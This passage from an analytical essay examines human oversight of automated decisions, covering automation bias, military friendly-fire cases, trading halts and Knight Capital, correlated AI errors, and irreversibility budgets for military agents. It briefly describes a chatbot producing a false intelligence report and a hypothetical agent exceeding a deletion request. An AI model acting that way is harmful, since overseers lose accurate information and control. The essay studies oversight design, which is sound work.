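Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to overlook a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it. Keating also describes it as the rise in the human share of errors as systems become more automated, but that share can rise just because the machines make fewer errors. If machines make 90 errors and people make 10, and engineers then cut the machines' errors to 10, the human share rises from 10% to 50% without anyone becoming more careless. Experiments avoid this confusion by deliberately giving people wrong advice and measuring how much worse they do.

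People's decisions can become much less accurate after they hear a machine's opinion. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed more than 500 people a rapid series of aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to identify one of the pictures from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and when it disagreed, people usually reversed their choice. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The participants were not soldiers, and someone with a hazy memory may sensibly defer to a machine that seems to have seen more. But the experiment does show that human review adds little if the reviewer gives way whenever the machine disagrees.

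Experience makes people less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. These radiologists were doing their own job, without the pressure of an incoming missile.

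Training in AI didn't remove the effect either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's recommendations available. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors, and that group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, suggest one reason a short course might fail. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with help from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

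None of these experiments measured a trained weapons crew, so their percentages are not reliable values for c in the formula. But they give reason not to assume that c is high just because the reviewers are qualified or have time to think.

### People who decided and still erred

People can fire at the wrong target even when their equipment gives them correct data. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain fired seven minutes later. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's equipment had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft sending a civilian code, but crew members had reported a descending F-14 fighter. Fogarty pointed to stress,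 fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data to fit what the crew expected.

A few minutes would have been enough to read the altitude off a screen, so the ratio was probably above one. The crew had correct information and time to use it, but still made a mistake. A machine would have spared the airliner if its rule was to fire only at descending aircraft, but not if its rule was to fire at anything that approached and ignored radio warnings.

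Thirty-six years later, another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook friendly jets for enemy missiles. Early on 22 December 2024, it fired at two F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, after Houthi forces in Yemen attacked the carrier's group with drones and missiles. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times.

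The Navy's investigation established more about this case than anyone has about most such errors. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives its main findings:

- The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, and the people on watch didn't know that it wasn't working that night.
- The data link that shared aircraft positions had also been failing for weeks.
- A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots.
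- The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was directing.

The watch believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong on the information available to him and concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it. The published version leaves out many of the conclusions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, weak cohesion in the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning nobody pushed back hard enough.

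The attempt to stop the firing was also too slow. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio at about the time of the first shot, and the second shot followed roughly a minute later. According to Air Force Times, the officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. If the watch had one minute to stop the second shot and needed five, the ratio of time available to time needed was about 0.2. A competent watch should have been quicker, but anyone who relies on an emergency stop ought to measure how long the actual crew takes to use it.

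A fully automatic ship might have made the same mistake, because its IFF would have been broken too. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and told reporters it had spent more than $55 million since the incident on fixing faults in the Aegis combat system. The Gettysburg case is therefore stronger evidence against poor identification than against human judgment. The Vincennes case gives more support to automation, because the equipment gave correct readings and the crew misread them.

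Much less is known about the three American F-15Es shot down over Kuwait in March 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and said all six aircrew were safe. It left the cause to an investigation. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, relays press reports, which officials had not confirmed, that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired all three missiles while responding to drones. If that is true, a pilot made the same mistake three times in one engagement, but the reports don't include what he saw or how long he had.

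Ramos, the former Ranger officer who argues for human judgment, describes a mistake he made despite having more help than most commanders get. His snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts suggested that fighters were closing in. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. His sources may have agreed because they were all interpreting the same movement with the same warning in mind. Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting one decide in close ground combat, where recognising a threat often means working out what someone intends. He is more willing to accept autonomous weapons in the open sea or at high altitude.

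These cases became known because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often people make mistakes. But they show that we shouldn't assume human decisions are safe and require evidence only for the machine's.

### A false report in a familiar format

A person can also have hours to decide and still approve a machine's mistake if nobody tells them that a machine was involved. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that a false intelligence report in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, had described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military began preparing to intercept the ship.

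*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes the incident based on accounts from CNN's sources. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into the report's origins "only just before the planned operation" (CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026) and called the operation off.

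The account relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. Nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding.

Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias, which may describe the analyst but describes the later readers less well. They couldn't overtrust a chatbot if they didn't know one had written the report. They trusted a format that normally means an analyst has weighed the sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

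The episode also supports human review, since people found the mistake before anyone boarded the ship by going back to the underlying intelligence. Rereading the finished report, however slowly, would probably not have helped. So the review time has to include checking the evidence behind the recommendation, and the reviewer must have access to that evidence.

### Setting the limits beforehand

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that if people are least reliable when they have seconds to act, perhaps their judgment should come earlier. Most people want a human override above all where errors are lethal and irreversible. Those are often also the situations with the least time, the worst information and the most stress, which make the override least dependable.

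Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van like one that intelligence has linked to a threat. They have to decide from its movements and timing whether it carries explosives or a family. He argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing anyone. Either way, somebody has to choose how many missed threats to accept in exchange for fewer civilian deaths. He wants commanders to make that choice in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, and the system to apply it consistently.

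One objection to delegation is that combat keeps producing situations that no designer foresaw. Santoro replies that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data is probably also too new for one exhausted operator. He limits this claim to people with "no more information than the system itself possesses", but operators often have more. Someone in the Gettysburg's control room could have learned from the carrier that aircraft were still returning, even though the ship's IFF couldn't show it.

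Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person who did better than a computer in the time available. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a Soviet early warning centre when its computers reported one American missile and then four more. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly begin with five missiles, that he didn't trust the newly installed system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

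Petrov's reasoning holds up as a calculation. If false alarms are ten times as common as real attacks, the odds of a real attack start at 1 in 10. If nearly every false alarm would show only a few missiles, but only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few, the odds fall to about 1 in 1,000. The computer had evaluated the satellite signal, and Petrov added what he knew about nuclear strategy and about the computer.

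Santoro could answer that engineers can write Petrov's reasons down as a simple rule, such as "Don't report an attack until radar confirms it." But nobody had written a rule that covered the case, and Petrov noticed what was missing. He is also famous because he was right. If an officer had dismissed a genuine warning for equally clever reasons, the case would be an argument for taking people out of the system. Petrov also had time to doubt the warning, because radar would have shown within minutes if he was wrong, while others could still respond. A Patriot operator who doubts a missile warning may have no time left to change their mind.

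A bad limit set in advance affects more than the one decision an officer's bad judgment would, because it applies everywhere at once, as the relay settings did in August 2003. Santoro wants people to remain as "vigilant monitors" who watch for patterns of failure and don't second-guess single shots. Hawley's evidence on vigilance counts against this, though a pattern that develops slowly over hours or days at least allows more time than a single shot. Commanders in Iraq stepped in after the loss of the Tornado, but that didn't save the F/A-18.

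Which side is right depends on what the person can add. If the ratio is below one, or the operator sees only the machine's own conclusion, Santoro's case is strong, and effort spent on a last-second override would be better spent setting the limits. If there is time and the person has a separate source of information, a veto can catch mistakes that no designer anticipated. It is especially valuable when a mistaken action would be catastrophic and the person can call for more information before the window closes. With nuclear warnings, even if a person only rarely catches a false alarm, as Petrov did, that may justify many needless delays.

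### Approval fatigue with software agents

When a software agent asks permission to delete a file, its user usually has plenty of time to decide. But users who receive many harmless requests stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved the same share. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy provides more direct evidence that people stop reviewing actions one by one as they gain experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%.

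The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to supervising, which may be sensible when most mistakes are easy to correct. But an interruption has to come before the damage, and an agent can delete a folder in less than a second. For that action, the time ratio in supervised mode is far below one, even though a request for approval could have waited for hours.

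The guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, so someone who gives an agent 50 tasks a day would get about 79 requests. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the user would see a harmful one roughly every 13 days, after approving about a thousand others. This is close to the Patriot crew's job, though the user would have to respond more often.

Asking less often would therefore probably make each approval a better check. Making copies first and permitting routine steps in advance would both reduce the number of requests, leaving the user's attention for actions that can't be undone. A company can test whether its staff are paying attention by planting harmful-looking requests that the system won't carry out, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. If the company plants 50 of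 these requests over a few months and staff approve 30, they have caught 20 of them, or 40%, and the company can use that rate as c in the formula.

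## Limit the damage of wrong and simultaneous actions: trading halts

The fifth check is how much harm a wrong action can do before something stops it from repeating or spreading. This matters because even a good reviewer misses some wrong actions, and a system that acts without approval has no reviewer. A needless trading halt usually ends automatically after fifteen minutes. But in 2012, a broker's faulty program kept trading for about 45 minutes because no automatic limit stopped it.

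### Three levels for the whole market

The American market-wide halt has three levels. If the S&P 500 closed at 6,000 the day before, they are:

| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

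Each of the two short halts can happen only once a day, so together they close the market for at most 30 minutes. Most bad days don't come near the first level. For example, the S&P 500 was down 3.7% on 20 November 2026 (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*), which is equivalent to a fall from 6,000 to 5,778.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and their advisers from large trading firms, describes how a halt happens. A central data service receives the index every second, compares it with the three levels and alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. At CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index, staff stop trading by hand when they hear the announcement on a conference call. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, and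 traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays.

The exchanges have moved the levels several times, twice to correct an error after the event. The first version, from 1988, counted points on the Dow Jones index, and its first trigger of 250 points was a fall of 12%. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, then about 5.4%. By October the Dow had risen so much that 350 points was only 4.54%, and the halt that followed was widely seen as needless. The exchanges switched to percentages and set the first level at 10%. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% within minutes and rebounded without triggering a halt. The exchanges treated this as a missed halt and lowered the first level to 7%.

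The direct effect of a delegated trading halt ends without anyone undoing it, but investors' losses may be permanent. Suppose someone with $100,000 in shares wants to sell when the market is down 7%, for $93,000. If trading halts before they can sell and the market reopens down 9%, they get $91,000, and nobody repays the $2,000 difference. They might equally gain from the delay, but an investor who needs the money immediately can't wait to see whether prices recover.

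### Price bands for single stocks

A single share can crash while the index hardly moves. After the events of May 2010, the exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares and later replaced them with price bands, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

The LULD ("limit up/limit down") Plan restricts trades to a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% above and below that average for most large companies' shares and 10% for most others. It is wider for very cheap shares and, in many cases, near the close. If the average is $25 and the band is 5%, trades can take place only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

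The market-wide halt limits how far prices fall in a day, while the bands limit how fast they move. A share that falls steadily by 4% every five minutes loses about 18% in 25 minutes without leaving a 5% band, because the average falls with it.

### Four halts in ten days

Before 2020, the market-wide halt had triggered on only one day, in October 1997. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, it triggered four times in ten days, always at the first level:

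| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices soon moved no more wildly than on other days that spring. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and they compared the four days that had halts with days that didn't. They couldn't observe how 12 March would have gone without a halt.

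Even a trigger that depends on one number can act late if that number is outdated. The index uses a share's previous closing price until the share first trades, and on 9 March many shares opened late. If the true fall is 8% but only 60% of the index by value has traded, the index shows a fall of only 4.8%. Connault (2020), an analyst at the exchange IEX, calculated that up-to-date prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01, about four minutes earlier. The halt lasts 15 minutes so that people can step in, since, as he points out, computers don't need that long to work out a new price. He leaves it to traders to judge whether they use the time.

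The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, summarises a second study of March 2020 in its press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The study examined shares just inside and just outside the S&P 500 and found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts. However, the firms that normally stand ready to trade with others were more reluctant to trade after market-wide halts than after single-stock ones.

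The largest of these studies, *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, is a working paper from the EU's markets regulator ESMA. It covers Europe, where halts apply to single securities. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) recorded 8,896 halts between April and December 2016, and could compare the ten minutes before and after for about half of them. Prices moved less after the halt, but trading cost more. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened by an average of 0.79 basis points (hundredths of a percent), and by 3.44 in the first two minutes.

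They acknowledge that they had no control group. This is a serious weakness because halts come when prices are moving unusually fast, and such movements often slow down anyway. The main comparison also left out halts that came within ten minutes of another in the same security. On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, these made up more than half of about 1,250 halts. A separate analysis of that day found that volatility and trading costs fell after a series of such closely spaced halts, so the result for ordinary days may not hold in a crisis.

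### Whether a nearby limit speeds up selling

The prospect of a trading halt may make a market fall worse, which economists call the magnet effect, so a calmer market afterwards doesn't show that the halt did more good than harm. Suppose an investor may need cash this afternoon and would lose 3% of their holding if a halt locked them in. If the chance of a halt is 1%, the expected loss is only 0.03%. If the index is close to the limit that triggers a halt and the chance is 60%, the expected loss is 1.8%, so the investor is better off selling now at any discount smaller than that. When many investors do this, the index moves closer to the limit and the chance of a halt rises again.

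Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built this reasoning into a market model and solved it with and without a halt. With a halt, prices were generally lower and became much more volatile as they neared the limit. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) reports that they then tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of further falls all rose as the market neared the limit.

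Those data fit the model, but bad news can produce the same pattern by pushing the market down and making it more volatile. The model isolates the effect of the halt by comparing two imaginary markets that differ only in whether they have one. The data don't allow that comparison because they come from a single futures market that always had the halt.

The Working Group rejects the magnet effect because the index kept falling past 7% on all four days, and on 11 March it fell 6.07% and then turned back. This argument is weak because the theory is about how fast prices fall before the limit, not whether they stop there, and one day's reversal can't show that nobody sold early. The World Federation of Exchanges offers better evidence against the effect, finding that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

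According to Guillaumie and colleagues, Brogaard and Roshak (2016) compared shares that had single-stock halts with shares that didn't yet have them, which was possible because the American regulator introduced the halts in stages. They found fewer and milder extreme price moves where halts applied, and no magnet effect. Studies of exchanges in Taiwan, India and South Korea did find a magnet effect, though in Taiwan the evidence was strong only for rising prices.

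The disagreement may partly reflect how close the limits are to normal price movements. A 7% limit is far from an ordinary day's trading in New York, but prices in a volatile market are nearly always close to a tight limit. Chen told Vereckey that limits should be wider where prices normally move more. He also said regulators should consider direct signs of disorder as well as how far prices have fallen. He saw no obvious signs of disorder before the four halts of March 2020, so by that standard all four would be false actions.

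Even if the magnet effect is real, halts can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending in Chen and colleagues' model on why people trade. A halt harms people who are trying to reduce their risk but may protect others from their own irrational speculation, and an index doesn't show which of these motives is behind the trades.

### August 2015 and January 2016

On 24 August 2015, single-stock halts multiplied after American share prices fell sharply at the opening. Each pause followed its rule, but pausing many shares separately makes exchange-traded funds hard to price. These funds hold a basket of shares, and traders keep a fund's price in line by comparing it with the prices of those shares. Suppose a fund holds 100 shares in equal amounts and 20 of them are paused. If each paused share could reopen anywhere from 5% to 25% down, the fund's value is uncertain by 4%. Traders who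 can't tell what the fund is worth stop bidding or bid very low, and the fund can then hit its own price band and pause too. The market-wide halt was never triggered, because the index didn't fall 7% that day.

China's market-wide halt failed faster. It took effect on 1 January 2016, after a year in which share prices had crashed. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Guillaumie and colleagues report that the index fell far enough to trigger both halts on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed 30 minutes after opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, and the index rose 2% the next day.

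The two levels were close together. After a close of 6,000, trading would pause at 5,700 and end for the day at 5,580, so an investor who came back after the pause knew that a further fall of 120 points would lock them in until the next day. From the same close, the American rule leaves 780 points between the first pause and a closure for the day. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also conclude that the halts failed. The magnet effect is a plausible explanation, but prices might have fallen sharply that week anyway, and one day's recovery doesn't prove that the rule caused the fall.

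Keeping the limits secret is one possible remedy, since investors can't rush to trade before a limit is reached if they don't know what it is. About half of the European exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues examined don't publish their limits. But secrecy also makes it harder for traders to prepare for a halt and offer to buy when the market reopens, and there is no clear evidence yet on which effect is larger.

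### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. The program malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how.

In the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned the function on. A counter used to stop the function once an order was filled. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so when the first orders arrived, the eighth server kept sending more orders after they were filled.

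In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The losses brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

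People at Knight had chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior employees saw the unwanted shares piling up but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Trying to fix the problem, Knight then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

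The SEC found several safeguards missing:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the program with the orders that had entered it.
- The account where the unwanted trades collected had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders.
- The main monitoring tool needed a person to watch it, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- No second technician had to check the installation.
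- No procedure told staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight would have lost far less if it had enforced the $2 million limit automatically. It accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the program would have reached the limit in under a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which would be about $140,000 on $2 million.

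A market-wide halt would have been no substitute. Knight was buying and selling in similar amounts, so its trades were unlikely to cause the 7% fall in the index that triggers such a halt, even though 37 individual stocks moved by more than 10%. Pausing those stocks one at a time would have let the program keep trading the others and resume trading the paused stocks when they reopened.

### Limits that apply before the action

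A pre-trade limit checks an order before it leaves the firm. The American rule that Knight broke already required brokers to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed a preset capital limit. In the EU, exchanges must reject orders that exceed preset prices or volumes.

Limits on single orders can't catch a fault like Knight's, in which each order looks ordinary and the harm comes from the number of orders. Catching it requires a limit on the running total, including orders sent but not yet filled. Suppose the limit is $2 million, the firm has bought $1.9 million of shares, and five orders of $100,000 each are outstanding. A check that counts only completed trades would let the program send another order, even though the outstanding ones could take the total to $2.4 million. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits that left out unfilled orders in this way.

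A stop control shuts a system down when the system reaches a limit or a person gives the order. It should run separately from the system it stops, since a single fault could otherwise disable both. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its trading strategies, but not for this program.

The same controls suit software agents. If a user asks an agent to remove three old files and it issues 300 deletions, a separate program can detect the mismatch without judging whether any particular deletion was wrong. A cap of 20 deletions an hour would limit the loss even if the agent's instructions and reasoning were flawed and its user wasn't paying attention. The cap would also delay some legitimate work, so the right limit depends on how much harm a missed action would do.

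Stopping must also be safe. When Knight stopped trading, it still had to sell shares it didn't want, but it was no longer buying more. A ship's gun that reaches a firing limit during an attack, however, leaves the ship exposed to the next missile.

### One mistake in many copies

Knight's first error affected one server in eight, and the attempted repair spread it to all eight. Companies that run many copies of one AI model start out closer to the second situation, because the copies have the same training and often the same instructions.

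Suppose 100 copies each take a wrong action on 1% of days. On average, there will be one wrong action a day whether or not the errors are related. What changes is how they are spread over time. If N is the number of copies, p the probability that each one errs and ρ the correlation between any two copies' errors, the variance of the daily total is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day is from the average, is the square root of this.

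| Errors | Average per day | Standard deviation | Chance that ten or more copies err on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 1 | 1.0 | About 1 in 13 million |
| Slightly related (ρ = 0.1) | 1 | 3.3 | Depends on how the errors cluster |
| Fully shared (ρ = 1) | 1 | 9.9 | 1 in 100 |

When errors are independent, the share of copies that are wrong on any day settles near 1% as the number of copies grows. But when all 100 copies share the same errors, they are all wrong on one day in 100 and all right on the other 99. A company that tested the system for a month would therefore probably see a perfect record.

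Even a weak correlation between errors removes most of the benefit of using many copies. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the errors of 100 copies average out only as well as those of about nine independent systems, and adding more copies can't raise that figure above ten.

Clustered errors matter most when harm grows faster than the number of errors, as when relays trip together on a strained power grid. Suppose each copy of an AI manages a portfolio, and one mistaken sale lowers the market by 0.1%. One such sale would go unnoticed, but a hundred at once would lower the market by 10%, enough to trigger the first trading halt and frighten other investors into selling.

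Copies of an AI can do damage by acting at the same time even if none of them is mistaken. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare runs on securities markets to bank runs, in which people coordinate their decisions badly. If each trader expects the others to sell, each has good reason to sell first, even though the resulting sell-off is ruinous for all of them. Testing one copy at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each copy would be making a defensible choice.

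Using models from different developers may help, but a buyer should measure how often the models fail on the same cases. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of a set of difficult cases. If their errors were independent, both would fail on only 0.25% of the cases, and the second model would be right on 95% of the cases the first got wrong. If they instead share failures on 3% of the cases, the second is right on only 40% of the cases the first got wrong.

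Staggering updates also limits shared errors, provided someone checks each stage before the next begins. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but nobody checked the result.

### A budget for irreversible actions

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a running total for military AI agents that counts irreversible consequences instead of money. Every action has a score from 0 to 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release weapons scores 1. The agent adds up the scores of its actions, and when the total reaches its irreversibility budget, it must pause until a person authorises it to continue. It must also present its planned actions with their expected scores, so that a commander can see the total rising.

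This improves on grading actions one at a time because it can catch many small steps that together do lasting damage. Sahoo illustrates it with a scenario but doesn't test it, and some of the scenario's numbers are inconsistent with each other.

Eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. Each has a budget of 5.0, for a total of 40.0, but the group as a whole has a budget of 25.0. A separate control score also restricts the drones. It can't be higher than the fraction of the budget that is left, and when it falls below 0.6, a drone may take only reversible actions. A drone that has used more than 2.0 of its 5.0 is therefore already restricted, and its last permitted action could take it to 3.0 at most. If the score applies to each drone separately, all eight together could use no more than 24.0 without fresh authorisation, so the group's limit would never take effect. The commander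 gets a warning about the shrinking budget only when 70% is gone, well after the restriction has begun.

The budget also does little to prevent a single terrible action. The pause comes only once the total has reached the limit, so a budget of 5.0 on its own would allow five weapons releases first. The control score would reduce that to three. An action that must never happen without approval needs its own rule, and the budget check should come before each action and include that action's score.

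### Who scores the actions

Sahoo divides the work among several institutions. Developers build in the scores, the agencies that buy the system verify them, commanders set the budget for each mission, and national regulators set standards for the scoring method. This at least keeps developers from checking their own work. Developers have a reason to give actions low scores, since an agent that pauses less often looks more capable. For example, a budget of 5.0 allows a drone to be repositioned 100 times if each move scores 0.05, but 250 times if each scores 0.02.

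Honest scorers can disagree just as much, as the review of Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes showed. A fixed score, like a fixed class, also ignores circumstances. Adding scores treats ten actions scored 0.1 as equal to one scored 1.0, but ten minor disclosures may be less harmful than one weapons release, or they may together reveal the position of a whole unit.

### When the budget runs out mid-operation

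An exchange can pause at almost any moment because trading can resume from where it stopped, but many other operations can't safely stop partway. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new system and deletes each old record after copying it. If its budget runs out halfway, half the records will be in each system, and perhaps neither system will work.

The problem is worse when failing to act also causes irreversible harm. Take the earlier example of nine missiles, each threatening 28 people, and suppose each interception scores 1 against a battery's budget of 5.0. The battery would stop after the fifth interception, and if nobody renewed the budget in time, the other four missiles could kill 112 people. A commander could set a much larger budget, but it would do little to limit mistaken shots on a quiet day.

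An enemy could also use up the budget, for example by sending decoys, and then jam the radio link so that nobody can renew it. Sahoo calls such attacks "denial-of-governance" and suggests hiding the exact thresholds and varying them at random. In an emergency, the agent falls back on a predefined safe behaviour such as returning to base, holding its position or switching off. Somebody has to choose among these beforehand, because holding position is sensible over an empty field, but a drone that does so under fire may be destroyed.

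An agent can avoid part of the problem by reserving its budget before it starts. Suppose moving the records requires 20 deletions at 0.1 each, and backing out safely could use another 0.5. The agent then needs 2.5 to begin. If it has only 1.5 left, it has to ask first, while stopping is still harmless. This works for tasks whose length is known in advance, so it doesn't work for most battles.

A group needs reservations too. If eight drones each check that the group has 1.0 left and then all act at once, they use 8.0. A central counter can prevent this if each drone must have its request granted before it acts, but only while the drones can reach the counter. For times when they can't, the commander could divide the group's limit of 25.0 into fixed shares of about 3.1 per drone. The group would then stay within its limit whichever links were lost, though one drone might run out while another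 still had part of its share left.

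## Gather enough evidence of reliability

A limit on damage reduces the harm from each error, but a buyer still needs to know how often the system will make errors. The sixth check is how strong the evidence of the error rate is and which conditions it covers. A clean record, which sellers like to cite, proves little if it is short.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A system with a high failure rate would rarely get through many trials, so we can ask which failure rate would leave only a 5% chance of a clean run:

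(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

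The Patriot units that engaged nine ballistic missiles in Iraq in 2003 apparently stopped all nine. With so few trials, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still 28%, so this record can't rule out a system that misses one missile in four. The record also counts only failures to stop missiles, so it leaves out the two friendly aircraft that Patriot units shot down in the same war.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team that wants to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. If the team corrects the fault, the corrected version is a new system, and its trial count starts from zero.

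The trials must also be independent. If testers run 100 scenarios 300 times each with trivial variations, they have 30,000 results but perhaps only 100 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.01%.

How many trials are enough depends on the costs of the two errors. By the action threshold F/(F + M), carrying out a system's proposals is better on average than ignoring them when the share of wrong ones is below M/(F + M). The rule of three then gives the number of clean proposals needed:

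n ≈ 3(F + M)/M

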